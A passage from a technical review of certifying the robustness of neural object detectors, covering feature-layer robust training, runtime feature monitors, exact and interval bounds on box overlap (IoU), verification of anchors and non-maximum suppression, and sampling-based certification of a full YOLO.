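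Gradient descent could plausibly find this solution. Smaller weights after the chosen layer narrow the bounds, and larger features keep the predictions accurate. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, scaling up almost any earlier layer can enlarge the features. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, discourages this rescaling but does not rule it out. If two layers start with equal sums of squared weights, scaling one up and the other down by ten multiplies their combined penalty by about 50.

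Cheng mentions no frozen layers in the lane experiment, so the network could have lowered its robust loss by scaling up its features, without becoming more robust. The attack on pixels was a weak test, but rescaling could not have improved its result. Converting κ to ε also prevents rescaling from making the network look more robust, because multiplying the features by c multiplies L by c and therefore divides κ/L by c.

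A frozen backbone has a fixed L, so proving the head safe for twice the κ doubles the certified ε, provided the perturbation is added where the frozen layers end. Cheng describes this arrangement for PIXOR, but the printed code adds κ after two convolutions in the head, and robust training can change both of them. Training can therefore multiply the second convolution's weights and biases by c and divide the third's weights by c.

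The code also allows batch normalisation just before the perturbation. This cancels any rescaling in the previous layer, but training can raise the normalisation's learned scale factor instead. Fixing that factor at 1 would prevent this and give κ a usable unit, so that a κ of 0.01 would be a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation over the training data.

Normalisation still doesn't limit how abruptly a feature responds to the image. A feature could be close to −1 for images below a certain average brightness and close to 1 for all others. If half the images are on each side, its standard deviation is about 1. A head could easily tolerate a κ of 0.5, but a tiny change in brightness near the threshold would move the feature by almost 2. To exclude such features, training has to limit L itself, as it does for Lipschitz-constrained detectors.

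### COLT and TAPS: attacks inside a region computed from ε

Two methods for training classifiers also perturb an inner layer, but they calculate its perturbation size from the pixels. If the earlier layers multiply their features by c, the perturbation region grows by the same factor, so rescaling gives no advantage.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out the objective of COLT, or convex layer-wise adversarial training. COLT starts with ordinary adversarial training on pixels and then moves through the network in stages. At each stage:

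1. The layers before the chosen layer stay frozen.
2. COLT computes a zonotope that contains every feature vector these layers can produce from pixels within ε.
3. PGD searches the zonotope for the vector with the highest loss.
4. The remaining layers train on that vector, with a penalty on unstable ReLUs in the next layer.

COLT gradually blends the loss of each stage into that of the next. The attack may miss the worst vector, so a low training loss is not a certificate. A separate verifier produces the certificate after training by solving an exact but computationally demanding optimisation problem.

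Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, point out that COLT never trains the frozen layers to keep the region small. COLT also takes almost two days to train a four-layer network. Their method, TAPS, trains all layers together. It propagates the pixel intervals through the first part of the network with IBP and then runs PGD inside the resulting feature box. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

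For joint training, TAPS needs a rule for how the attacked vector depends on the box around it. If the attack finds a value at the lower end of its interval, the lower bound receives the full gradient. This share falls linearly to zero at the middle of the interval. The upper bound likewise receives the full gradient at the upper end and none at the middle. The earlier layers thus learn to narrow the box on the sides where the attack raised the loss.

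Mao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The entries give clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 |
| TAPS | 75.1 / 61.6 | 49.8 / 35.1 |

COLT and TAPS clearly beat IBP at the smaller radius, but at the larger one TAPS only matches IBP's certified accuracy and COLT falls well below it. The gains at the small radius may not require perturbed features. De Palma and colleagues attacked pixels in a range at least 1.6 times as wide as the target and added an IBP-based penalty on unstable ReLUs. At 2/255 they reached 78.2% clean and 62.0% certified accuracy in less than a third of COLT's training time.

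TAPS also provides some evidence on which layer to choose. On handwritten digits with an ε of 0.3, Mao and colleagues varied how many of the six ReLU layers came after the split, where the attack applies. Increasing the number from one to six raised clean accuracy from 97.9% to 98.9% but lowered certified accuracy from 93.6% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, moving the split towards the input raised certified accuracy over most of the range, but only with a precise branch-and-bound verifier; IBP and CROWN-IBP soon failed to certify the networks. The best layer therefore depends on the radius and on the verifier available after training.

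### Feature attacks and noise without a proof

TAPS normally multiplies its attack-based loss by an ordinary IBP loss. When Mao and colleagues removed the IBP loss on the digit task, the network still classified 94.5% of the images correctly under attack, but the verifier could certify only 17.5% of the images it had time to check. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that when the bounds are loose, damaging feature vectors are easy to find well inside the region, so training on them does little to tighten the bounds. The paper therefore combines a loss from feature attacks with an interval loss.

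Other work uses feature attacks without computing bounds, so it provides no certificate. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks with robust input layers were highly susceptible to small perturbations at inner layers. Its method, latent adversarial training, fine-tunes such networks on attacks at a feature layer. The paper reports better accuracy under attack and a slight gain on clean images. The vulnerability is hard to interpret because there is no fixed unit for judging whether a feature change is "small", and the changed features may not correspond to any image.

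Training on random feature noise is weaker still, because the noise almost never comes close to the worst case. Each output of PIXOR's last convolution is a weighted sum of 864 features. If the weights were all equal in size, moving every feature by κ in the worst direction would change the output 864 times as much as moving one feature by κ. Independent noise, spread evenly between −κ and κ, would typically change it only √(864/3), or about 17, times as much.

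| Method | What changes | How training chooses the change | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng's robust loss | Features, by up to κ | Intervals cover all changes | For features, if the loss is zero |
| COLT | Features reachable from pixels within ε, and some others | PGD inside a zonotope | For pixels, from a separate verifier |
| TAPS | The same, with a box | PGD inside the box | For pixels, from a separate verifier |
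| Latent adversarial training | Features | Attack | None |
| Random feature noise | Features | Random draw | None |

### Checking the features while the system runs

A running system does not have the clean original of an attacked image. It can only search the stored training examples for one whose features are all within κ of the attacked image's features. If that example has zero robust loss, the system can rely on the guarantee.

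For a small feature layer, this takes little computation. Cheng's lane network applied κ at a layer named "fc40", presumably after its 40 neurons. Forty values for each of the 3,626 TuSimple training frames come to about 145,000 numbers. PIXOR has 3.36 million features per scan, which take about 13 megabytes in single precision. A thousand scans would take 13 gigabytes, and a search through them would have to finish before the next scan arrives.

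A larger problem is that matches will be rare. If the 40 features were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that a new frame is within 0.01 of a particular stored frame in every feature would be at most 0.02⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁸. Real features are strongly correlated, so the true chance is much higher, but a monitor this strict would probably still reject most ordinary road scenes. A larger κ would accept more of them, but the guarantee for the head would then be harder to prove.

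Cheng's 2020 range monitor accepts far more inputs, but some of them combine feature values from different training examples and fall outside the guarantee. Storing a separate box for each training example at the monitored layer would avoid this, and the robust loss already computes the necessary intervals.

If a new input's values at that layer all fall inside one example's box, its output lies within that example's output bounds. If the loss is zero, the output is therefore also within tolerance. This holds even if the input's earlier features differ from the example's by more than κ, so the check accepts every input that the original search would accept, and possibly others.

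No check on the features can detect information that the backbone has discarded. If a road with an obstacle produces the same features as the empty road, the monitor accepts the image, and the guarantee ensures that the detector reports an empty road.

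## Bounding the overlap between predicted and true boxes

After bounding the corners of a predicted box, a verifier must still show that the box overlaps the true one enough. Cohen and colleagues published two ways to turn intervals on the four corner coordinates into one interval on intersection over union (IoU), under the name IBP IoU in 2024 and VerifIoU in the 2025 conference version. The simpler method applies an interval rule to each operation in the IoU formula. The exact method computes the smallest and largest IoU that the corner intervals allow. Both take the corner intervals as given, so they work with any technique that bounds the network's output.

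### Interval rules for the IoU formula

The true box is [g₀, g₁, g₂, g₃], where (g₀, g₁) is its lower left corner and (g₂, g₃) is its upper right corner. The predicted box is [z₀, z₁, z₂, z₃], where each zᵢ lies between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. The smallest box within these bounds is the inner box [u₀, u₁, l₂, l₃], and the largest is the outer box [l₀, l₁, u₂, u₃]. Every possible prediction contains the inner box and lies inside the outer one.

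The predicted area therefore lies between the areas of the inner and outer boxes. The area shared with the true box lies between the inner box's share and the outer box's share. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the shared area, so interval subtraction and division give

lower bound = least shared area / (true area + greatest predicted area − least shared area)

upper bound = greatest shared area / (true area + least predicted area − greatest shared area).

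Suppose the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10] and each predicted coordinate can differ from the true one by up to 1. The inner box then measures 8 by 8 and the outer box 12 by 12.

| Quantity | Least | Greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted area | 64 | 144 |
| Shared area | 64 | 100 |
| Union | 100 + 64 − 100 = 64 | 100 + 144 − 64 = 180 |
| IoU | 64/180 = 0.36 | 100/64 = 1.56, which can be cut to 1 |

A lower bound of 0.36 cannot certify the usual threshold of 0.5, but no predicted box here has an IoU of 0.36. The bound is loose because of the dependency problem. The calculation takes the shared area from the inner box and the predicted area from the outer box, and no single prediction can match both. The least union, 64, is even smaller than the true box, which the union must contain.

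Part of the loss is easy to recover because enlarging the predicted box never shrinks the union. The union is therefore largest for the outer box, where it is 144 rather than 180. This raises the lower bound to 64/144, or about 0.44, which is still too low because the numerator and denominator come from different boxes.

### Moving one edge at a time

The exact method relies on a property of IoU. Moving one coordinate of the predicted box towards its true value while the other three stay fixed never lowers the IoU, and moving it away never raises it. The best position for each edge is therefore the true one, wherever the other edges are.

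Take the right edge. If it already lies beyond the true right edge, moving it further right adds to the union but not to the shared area, so the IoU falls. If it lies short of the true edge, moving it right enlarges the shared area but may also enlarge the union, and it is less obvious that the ratio rises. Let the predicted box have width W and height H, and let the shared rectangle have width w and height h. With A for the true area and U for the union, the slope of the IoU is

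h(A + H(W − w)) / U².

This is positive because the shared rectangle cannot be wider than the predicted box. If the boxes do not overlap, the IoU stays zero until they do. The same argument applies to the other three edges, and Cohen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the partial derivatives.

The largest IoU follows at once. Each coordinate takes its true value if its interval contains that value, and otherwise takes the nearer end of the interval:

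zᵢ = min(max(gᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ).

In the example, every interval contains the true value, so the largest IoU is 1. If the left edge instead lay between 6 and 8, the largest IoU would be 0.4, from the box [6, 0, 10, 10]. Every input in the perturbation set, including the original image, would then fail a threshold of 0.5, so the upper bound would also be enough to decide the result.

The smallest IoU that the intervals allow is reached at a box whose four coordinates are all at ends of their intervals. Along each coordinate, the IoU rises and then falls, so moving that coordinate to whichever end gives the lower IoU never increases the IoU. Repeating this for all four coordinates turns any allowed box into one with every coordinate at an end. There are 2⁴ = 16 such boxes, and the smallest IoU among them is the minimum. If an interval lies entirely on one side of the true value, only its far end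 can give the minimum, so fewer boxes need to be checked.

Symmetry reduces the 16 boxes in the example to six cases.

| Size of predicted box | Number of boxes | Shared area | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 1 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 8 by 10 | 4 | 72 | 108 | 0.67 |
| 10 by 10 | 4 | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| 8 by 12 | 2 | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |
| 10 by 12 | 4 | 90 | 130 | 0.69 |
| 12 by 12 | 1 | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

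The smallest IoU is 0.64, so the exact method certifies the 0.5 threshold, which the operation-by-operation method could not. An implementation has to check all the combinations, because checking only the boxes with every coordinate at its lower end or every coordinate at its upper end would miss this minimum. Both of those boxes are shifted copies of the true box and have an IoU of 0.68.

If the intervals for the left and right edges touch or overlap, the predicted box could have zero width, so Cohen and colleagues set the lower bound to 0. They do the same for the height. The program should test for this before it evaluates the 16 boxes, because a box with both pairs of edges reversed has a negative width and a negative height, which multiply to give a positive area.

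When the detector predicts a square box perfectly on the clean image and the overlap threshold is 0.5, the exact method certifies the box as long as no coordinate can move by more than 14.6% of the box's side. The limit for the operation-by-operation method is 6.5%.

### Exact for the intervals, not for the network

"Exact" refers to the four corner intervals. The network may be unable to produce some of the boxes that these intervals allow, because all four coordinates depend on the same image. Suppose that a perturbation can only slide the predicted box diagonally, changing all four coordinates by the same amount, up to 1.5. The lowest IoU with the 10 by 10 true box that the perturbation can cause is 0.57. But the intervals also allow a 7 by 7 box in the middle, with an IoU of 0.49, so certification at a threshold of 0.5 fails.

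Brückner and colleagues tested how much this looseness matters. They reimplemented the bounds from Cohen's group in their verifier and compared them with their own, which start from intervals on a box's position and size. On an SSD, their IoU intervals were more than 50% tighter, but total verification times on the SSD and a small YOLOv2 differed by less than 6% in either direction. The verifier could split the perturbation set whenever the bounds were too wide, and the tighter bounds took longer to compute. The choice of IoU bound therefore matters most for a single-pass verifier, which cannot split the set.

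The 16-corner argument also assumes upright boxes. A lidar detector's box has a heading, and a change in heading moves all its corners at once. *COMMIT* (2024), a method for detectors that combine several sensors, describes each box by seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for the rotation angle. It converts intervals on these numbers into intervals on the corners' horizontal coordinates, then uses those to compute a lower bound on the IoU. It also splits the perturbation range into small pieces and keeps the lowest bound among them. The intervals come from randomised smoothing, and *COMMIT* divides the permitted probability of error among the pieces.

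### Tests on digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues tested both IoU bounds on two tasks, with 40 images for each. In the first, the network had to find a handwritten digit placed at a random position on a black image of 90 by 90 pixels. The digits were 28 by 28 pixels and came from MNIST, a standard dataset. The second task used LARD, a dataset for detecting runways during an aircraft's approach and landing. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe the original version as mostly synthetic images from Google Earth, with some manually labelled footage of real landings. Cohen's group used synthetic images of one airport in Reykjavík in clear weather, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels.

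Both networks consist of a few convolutions followed by fully connected layers, and they output only four coordinates. Brückner and colleagues call them toy models, which is fair as a description of their structure, since they have no anchors, scores or competing candidates. But the runway network is larger than the SSD that Brückner's group verified. Its layer sizes give it about 17 million parameters, nearly all in the first fully connected layer, while the SSD has 11 million.

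The measure is certified box accuracy, the share of boxes for which the lower bound on IoU is at least 0.5. The group computed the corner intervals with plain IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. These results are for the runway images at a noise radius of 0.0004.

| Method for the corners | IoU bounded one operation at a time | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0% | 8.3% |
| CROWN | 25.0% | 97.2% |

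Certifying boxes required both tight corner intervals and a tight IoU bound. With CROWN-IBP's wider corner intervals, even the exact IoU bound certified almost nothing. Plain IBP, applied to these ordinarily trained networks, certified no box in any experiment.

The advantage of the exact IoU bound depends on the size of the perturbation. On the digits, with CROWN, the exact bound certified 100% at a noise radius of 0.0002 and the other bound certified 97.4%. At 0.0004, the exact bound still certified 66.6% and the other certified none. On runways at 0.0006, the figures were 75.0% and 2.8%. The gap was smaller for brightness changes of 0.004 on runways, at 94.4% against 77.8%. The largest gap, 80 percentage points, came from a contrast change on the digits. The exact bound adds negligible computing time compared with the time CROWN needs to bound the corners.

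These percentages do not quite match the stated sample of 40 images. The runway results for noise and brightness are all multiples of 1/36, so 97.2% is 35 images and 25.0% is 9. The runway results for contrast fit a sample of 97. Comparisons between types of perturbation may therefore use different images. The comparison between the two IoU bounds is more reliable, because for the same corner intervals the exact bound certifies every box that the other bound does.

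The radii are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level, and any two different 8-bit images differ by more than that. The certificate would then cover additional images only if pixels can take values between grey levels, as they can when a larger picture is shrunk by averaging its pixels.

### Small boxes fail first

The true boxes in the runway images range from 70 to 706 pixels in size. These must be areas, since the images are only 256 pixels wide. A square box with an area of 706 pixels has sides of about 27 pixels, so the exact method can tolerate an uncertainty of up to 3.9 pixels in each coordinate. For a 70-pixel box, the limit is 1.2 pixels. The same shift in the corners can therefore prevent certification for a distant runway but not for a near one.

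Cohen and colleagues saw this pattern when they followed one aircraft approach with a brightness change of 0.002. In one image, the lower bound on IoU fell to 0.34. They conclude that the network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away, but the bound alone doesn't show this, because the network may never produce a box with an IoU that low. A brightness change has only one parameter, so they could have quickly looked for a real failure by testing a few hundred values.

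Even the distant images show the runway from only 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away, or about 600 to 2,000 metres. The approach segment that Bougacha and colleagues define for their new version of the dataset begins 6,000 metres out, and they use images of 1024 by 1024 pixels so that the runway is still recognisable there. At three times the distance, a runway appears roughly a third as wide and a third as high, so with images of 256 by 256 pixels, the tolerance of 1.2 pixels would shrink to about 0.4.

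### One runway, one candidate and a fixed label

The guarantee applies to images with a single object. The original LARD dataset fits this assumption because it contains only airports with one runway, but Bougacha and colleagues point out that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Their new version of the dataset covers 260 airports, including some with multiple runways. When parallel runways are in view, a certificate has to specify which predicted box belongs to which runway, and a box that shifts onto the neighbouring runway is a different failure from one that is slightly too small.

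Cohen and colleagues also assume that the highest-scoring candidate is the same box for every input in the perturbation set. This is trivially true for their test networks, which produce only one box. These networks also have no confidence score, so they return a box even for an image without a runway. A high certified box accuracy therefore shows that the box stays in place under perturbation, but not that the network can detect whether a runway is present.

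The third assumption is that the true box doesn't move. This is reasonable for noise and for changes in brightness and contrast, which leave the runway where it was. In a blog post on the method, *VerifIoU*, Rossetti (2026) objects that the assumption fails for rotation, shifting and scaling. Suppose the true box is again [0, 0, 10, 10] and the image shifts 4 pixels to the right. A detector that follows the runway perfectly has an IoU of only 0.43 with the old label, so it fails a threshold of 0.5. If the detector ignores the shift instead, its IoU with the old label is 1 and it passes, although its box now misses 40% of the runway.

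If the image is only shifted, the verifier can subtract the shift from the predicted coordinates, bound the differences and keep the old label, because IoU depends only on where the boxes lie relative to each other. Rotation is harder because the rotated runway no longer fills an upright rectangle. Rossetti suggests representing the runway as a polygon with many corners, for example 256, and certifying the overlap with it as the image and polygon rotate together.

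### From overlap to a usable crop

Cohen's group designed the method for landing systems that crop the image around the box. A second network finds the runway's corners in the crop, and a final step calculates the aircraft's position from them. The group combines its certificates with published ones for a corner-finding network by taking the smaller of the two noise levels. At full certified accuracy, the runway detector tolerates noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the corner-finding network tolerates 10⁻⁸, so the group gives 10⁻⁸ for the whole system.

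They call this combination naive, and it leaves a gap because the second certificate covers only small pixel changes within one fixed crop. When the predicted box moves, the crop moves with it, and many of its pixels change by far more than 10⁻⁸. To close the gap, a proof would have to cover every crop the corner intervals allow.

An IoU of 0.5 does not ensure that the crop contains the whole runway either. By the formula from Schuster and colleagues, if the only guarantee is an IoU of at least 0.64, a system must enlarge the predicted box by a factor of 2.125 to be certain of covering the true one. The corner intervals allow a much smaller margin. In the ±1 example, no edge of the predicted box can be more than 1 unit inside the true box, so moving each edge outwards by 1 unit always covers the true box. This enlarges the predicted box by a factor of at most 1.25, reached when the prediction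 is the smallest possible, 8 by 8.

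## Certifying a whole detector: anchors, competing boxes and suppression

The runway and digit networks of Cohen and colleagues output a single box as four corner coordinates. A standard detector instead outputs offsets to many anchors, scores each resulting box, and selects among the boxes using non-maximum suppression (NMS). A certificate for such a detector has to cover both the formula that turns offsets into corners and the selection among boxes. IoUCert, the verifier that Brückner and colleagues published in March 2026, does this for images with one object.

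### From offsets to boxes

For each anchor, the network predicts four offsets, which correct the box's horizontal centre, vertical centre, width and height. The formulas differ between detectors. The following formulas are for the horizontal centre, with offset o₁, and the width, with offset o₂.

| Detector | Horizontal centre | Width |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | p + v₁ · o₁ · a | a · exp(v₂ · o₂) |
| YOLOv2 | s · (σ(o₁) + p) | s · a · exp(o₂) |
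| YOLOv3, as tested | s · (2σ(o₁) − 0.5 + p) | s · a · (2σ(o₂))² |

Here p is the position of the anchor or its grid cell, a is the anchor's width, s is the width of a grid cell in pixels, σ is the sigmoid, and v₁ and v₂ are fixed positive constants. In the YOLOv3 version, every box is less than four times as wide as its anchor, because the sigmoid stays below 1.

Suppose a YOLOv2 cell with p = 6 is 4 pixels wide and its anchor is two cells wide. If the verifier has bounded o₁ by [−1, 1] and o₂ by [−0.1, 0.1], the box's centre lies between 25.1 and 26.9 pixels and its width is between 7.2 and 8.8 pixels. Converting the offset bounds to pixels adds no looseness, because each formula is an increasing function of a single offset.

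The next step loosens the bounds. The left and right edges are the centre minus and plus half the width, so each depends on both offsets. Bounding each edge separately gives a range of 20.7 to 23.3 pixels for the left edge and 28.7 to 31.3 for the right. These ranges allow a box only 5.4 pixels wide, although the network cannot produce one narrower than 7.2.

Detectors also repeat the prediction on several grids, so that coarse cells can handle large objects and fine cells small ones. The YOLOv3 models that Brückner and colleagues tested have two grids, with 16-pixel and 32-pixel cells, and three anchors per cell. A 64×64-pixel image then yields 60 candidate boxes, and a 128×128 image yields 240. A full-size YOLO with three grids yields 25,200 on a 640×640 image.

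### Keeping the limits on centre and size

IoUCert avoids the loss by never computing separate corner intervals. It treats the corners as unknowns but keeps the limits on the centre and size as constraints. If z₀ is the left edge and z₂ the right edge, the constraints are

2 × (lowest centre) ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2 × (highest centre)

lowest width ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ highest width,

and two more of the same form apply to the bottom and top edges. The verifier then finds the smallest and largest IoU among all boxes that satisfy the constraints.

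In the earlier example, the true box was [0, 0, 10, 10] and each predicted coordinate could differ from the true one by up to 1. Suppose those intervals came from a centre in [4.5, 5.5] and a size in [9, 11] on each axis. The corner intervals allow the 8 by 8 box [1, 1, 9, 9], which has an IoU of 0.64 with the true box. But the size limits rule out both this box and the 12 by 12 box at the other extreme.

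| Most extreme boxes still allowed | Shared area | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 81 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 9 by 11 | 90 | 109 | 0.83 |
| 11 by 11 | 100 | 121 | 0.83 |

The smallest IoU is now 0.81. Both methods would certify a threshold of 0.5, but only the one that keeps the constraints would certify 0.7.

If we plot the left edge on one axis and the right edge on the other, the corner intervals form a square, and the constraints form a diamond inside it with half the area. The same is true of the top and bottom edges, so only a quarter of the original set of boxes remains. The constraints also give the true minimum IoU for a 10 by 10 box that can only slide diagonally, by up to 1.5 along each axis. With the size fixed and only the centre moving, the minimum is 0.57, compared with the 0.49 given by the corner intervals.

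The search for the minimum and maximum needs only a short list of boxes. Brückner and colleagues prove that, for each axis, it is enough to check 13 points:

- the four corners of the diamond,
- the eight points where the lines of its four sides cross the true left or right edge,
- the point where both edges are true.

Combining 13 horizontal with 13 vertical possibilities gives at most 169 boxes. The program discards those that violate a constraint or have a negative width or height, and computes the IoU of the rest. In the ±1 example the crossings coincide with the diamond's corners, so only 25 different boxes remain.

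The printed pseudocode for this search needs two corrections. It starts the lower bound at 0 and the upper bound at 1, and since every IoU lies between these values, neither bound can ever tighten. The starting values should be swapped, and the "else if" between the two comparisons should become a separate "if", because otherwise the search would miss the minimum IoU if the box with that value came first.

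### Every box that might win

Bounds on the IoU of one box are of no use if another box might have the highest score. IoUCert therefore finds the highest lower bound on any box's score and keeps every box whose upper bound reaches that value. If three boxes have scores in [0.5, 0.9], [0.7, 0.8] and [0.3, 0.6], the highest lower bound is 0.7, so only the first two could have the highest score.

The verifier then bounds the IoU and class scores of every remaining candidate and returns one of three verdicts.

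| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Robust | Every candidate has the right class and enough overlap, and the winning score always reaches the threshold |
| Non-robust | No candidate can overlap enough, or no score can reach the threshold, or every candidate has the wrong class |
| Unknown | Anything else |

This rule allows the winning box to change within the perturbation set. For example, two neighbouring anchors may win under different perturbations, provided both boxes are good enough. Cohen and colleagues had to assume a fixed winner.

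The "non-robust" condition requires every image in the set to fail. It cannot hold for the full perturbation set of a correctly detected image, since that set contains the original. It becomes useful once branch-and-bound has split the set into pieces, because one piece on which every image fails is enough to disprove robustness.

Splitting also removes candidates that only seem to compete. Suppose a brighter image raises the score of box A steadily from 0.6 to 0.9, and box B always scores 0.1 less. The intervals [0.6, 0.9] and [0.5, 0.8] overlap, so B remains a candidate although it never wins. Cutting the brightness range into four equal parts gives [0.6, 0.675] for A and [0.5, 0.575] for B in the first part, which rules out B there. If too many candidates remain, IoUCert can skip the IoU calculation and split immediately.

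### Results on SSD and small YOLO models

Brückner and colleagues built IoUCert into Venus, an existing branch-and-bound verifier, and ran each test on 50 images that the detector handled correctly without perturbation. The SSD has 11.3 million parameters and finds runways in images of 128 by 128 pixels. Two YOLOv3-tiny models with 8.7 million parameters do the same at 64 and 128 pixels. The YOLOv2 model is a reduced version from the 2023 verification competition. It was trained on Pascal VOC photographs, and its test images contain one object each.

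The table gives the number of images, out of 50, that the verifier proved robust, first for brightness and then for contrast.

| Detector | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 45 / 47 | 40 / 42 | 9 / 30 | 0 / 14 |
| YOLOv2 | 50 / 50 | 47 / 50 | 28 / 48 | 4 / 36 |
| YOLOv3, 64 pixels | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 47 / 49 |
| YOLOv3, 128 pixels | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 42 / 43 | 40 / 40 |

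The verifier disproved robustness for all the remaining images except in three SSD queries, which timed out at a brightness change of 0.5. Apart from the SSD score at 0.5, these certified scores are also the true worst-case scores on the 50 images, which is rare for networks of this size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 grey levels.

The group also tested the YOLOv3 models on motion blur over five pixels, at four angles. With horizontal blur at full strength, 45 of 50 images were robust at 64 pixels and 49 of 50 at 128.

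All of these perturbations have one parameter, and none of the tests used independent pixel noise. IoUCert would accept such noise as an input set, and its IoU bounds would remain valid, but the experiments do not show whether the verification could finish.

Two other choices made the tests easier. The SSD and both YOLOv3 models use average pooling instead of max-pooling, which lowered mAP@50 only slightly at 64 pixels, from 86.9% to 86.6%. The group also cropped the YOLOv3 images so that the runway measured at least 10 pixels, which removes the distant runways that Cohen and colleagues found hardest to certify.

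The choice of images may explain part of the apparent advantage of smaller images in the YOLOv3 results, because each model was tested on its own 50 correctly detected images. The models also differ in accuracy, and the 128-pixel model is far more accurate, with an mAP@50 of 98.8%.

### Why tighter bounds saved so little time

On the SSD, IoUCert's IoU intervals were over 50% narrower than the corner-based ones but, as mentioned earlier, saved almost no time.

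Brückner and colleagues explain this by a trade-off. Suppose the older method explores n branches, the new one avoids s of them, and each remaining branch costs Δc more because of the longer IoU calculation. The time saved is

s × (cost of a branch with the new method) − n × Δc.

For the SSD at a brightness change of 0.05, the older bounds led to 1,236 branches over all 50 images and the new ones to 1,192. The new bounds therefore save time only if they add less than 44/1,236, or 3.6%, to the time each branch takes. In this test they were 3.8% slower.

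Avoiding a few branches affects the running time more than the time spent checking 169 boxes. Each image needed only about 24 branches, but each branch took about 17 seconds, presumably mostly to propagate bounds through the network. A narrower IoU interval doesn't speed up that propagation, so it saves time only when it settles a branch that would otherwise need another split.

That seldom happened, even though the intervals were so much narrower. One likely reason is that the width comparison covers about 54,000 intervals from all boxes, most of them from boxes that could never have had the highest score. The verifier can also be forced to split because it is uncertain which box has the highest score, no matter how precisely it knows each box's overlap.

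Time differences of a few per cent may not be meaningful. At a brightness change of 1, the two methods' times differed by 5% even though both explored the same 55 branches. At 0.8, both explored the same 59 branches in almost identical times.

### Adding the overlap test to the network

An alternative to a special IoU calculation is to express the overlap test as extra network layers and hand the result to a general verifier. Raviv and colleagues did this in the study described at the start. In a revised version, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, give the details. Verifiers generally do not support division by a variable, so they replace the condition IoU > t by

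shared area − t × union > 0,

which is equivalent and needs no division. One output neuron computes the left-hand side, and α,β-CROWN tries to prove that it is always positive.

This removes the division but not the dependency problem. In the ±1 example with t = 0.5, the shared area lies in [64, 100] and the union, bounded one operation at a time, in [64, 180]. The lower bound is then 64 − 90 = −26, which proves nothing, while the true minimum is 64 − 50 = 14. Linear bounds keep some of the dependence, but the verifier still has to relax the areas because they are products of two uncertain lengths. Brückner and colleagues attribute the looseness of this approach to maxima, minima and division, and their criticism of maxima and minima still applies to the version without division.

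The revision also closes the gap in the earlier definition of a false box. A box now counts as false if, for every real object, it either overlaps the object too little or has the wrong class.

Elboher and colleagues check overlap and class with two separate queries, doubling the time limit until both have an answer. For one box, this is equivalent to checking both properties together, because both hold for every image exactly when each holds for every image. The method would fail with several boxes, because one box might overlap the object while another had the right label. Both queries would then succeed although no single box was correct.

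The paper's networks add a classification head to the simple architecture of Cohen and colleagues, and each outputs one box. The tests cover runways, digits and 43 kinds of German traffic sign. On runways, the mean IoU on unchanged images is only 0.52, so with a threshold of 0.5 the typical detection has little margin to certify. The paper reports that the complete verifier solved significantly more queries than IBP-based methods. The paper leaves post-processing and images with several objects to future work.

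### Propagating sets of images

Sayak Chowdhury, Hardik Khandelwal and Meenakshi D'Souza took a third approach, set-based reachability analysis, in a conference paper listed in IIIT Bangalore's *Publication Lounge* (2025). Reachability analysis computes all the outputs that a set of inputs can produce, then checks whether any violate the property. According to Brückner and colleagues, the paper uses ImageStars and tests them on toy models.

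An ImageStar describes a set of images as one central image plus multiples of other images, with linear constraints on the multipliers. A uniform brightness change needs one extra image, in which every pixel is 1, while noise that varies independently at each pixel needs one extra image per pixel. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) introduced the representation with both exact and approximate algorithms, and found that the size of the input set strongly affects their performance.

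Convolutions and average pooling turn one ImageStar into another, so they add no error and take little time. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool that uses ImageStars, reports that ReLU and max-pooling layers take most of the computing time. The tool has analysed VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each, so size alone does not rule out the approach for a detector's backbone, at least for small input sets. But Brückner and colleagues note that the detector version does not support anchors, nonlinear box formulas or heads on several grids.

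### Sampling a full-size YOLO

All these methods work on reduced detectors. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO that takes 640 by 640 pixel colour images. They draw random perturbations and prove a statement about how often the detector loses an object, rather than proving that the property holds for every image in the set. Unlike randomised smoothing, this leaves the detector unchanged. The method has three steps.

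**Estimating the output range.** A YOLO with 25,200 candidates and 80 classes has about two million outputs. Bounding each one separately by sampling would require about a billion samples. Liu and colleagues instead run the detector on 30,000 perturbed images and record the largest deviation of each output from its clean value. Then they draw 5,000 new images and scale all the recorded deviations by the smallest single factor that makes them cover the new outputs too. This gives a box-shaped region of outputs.

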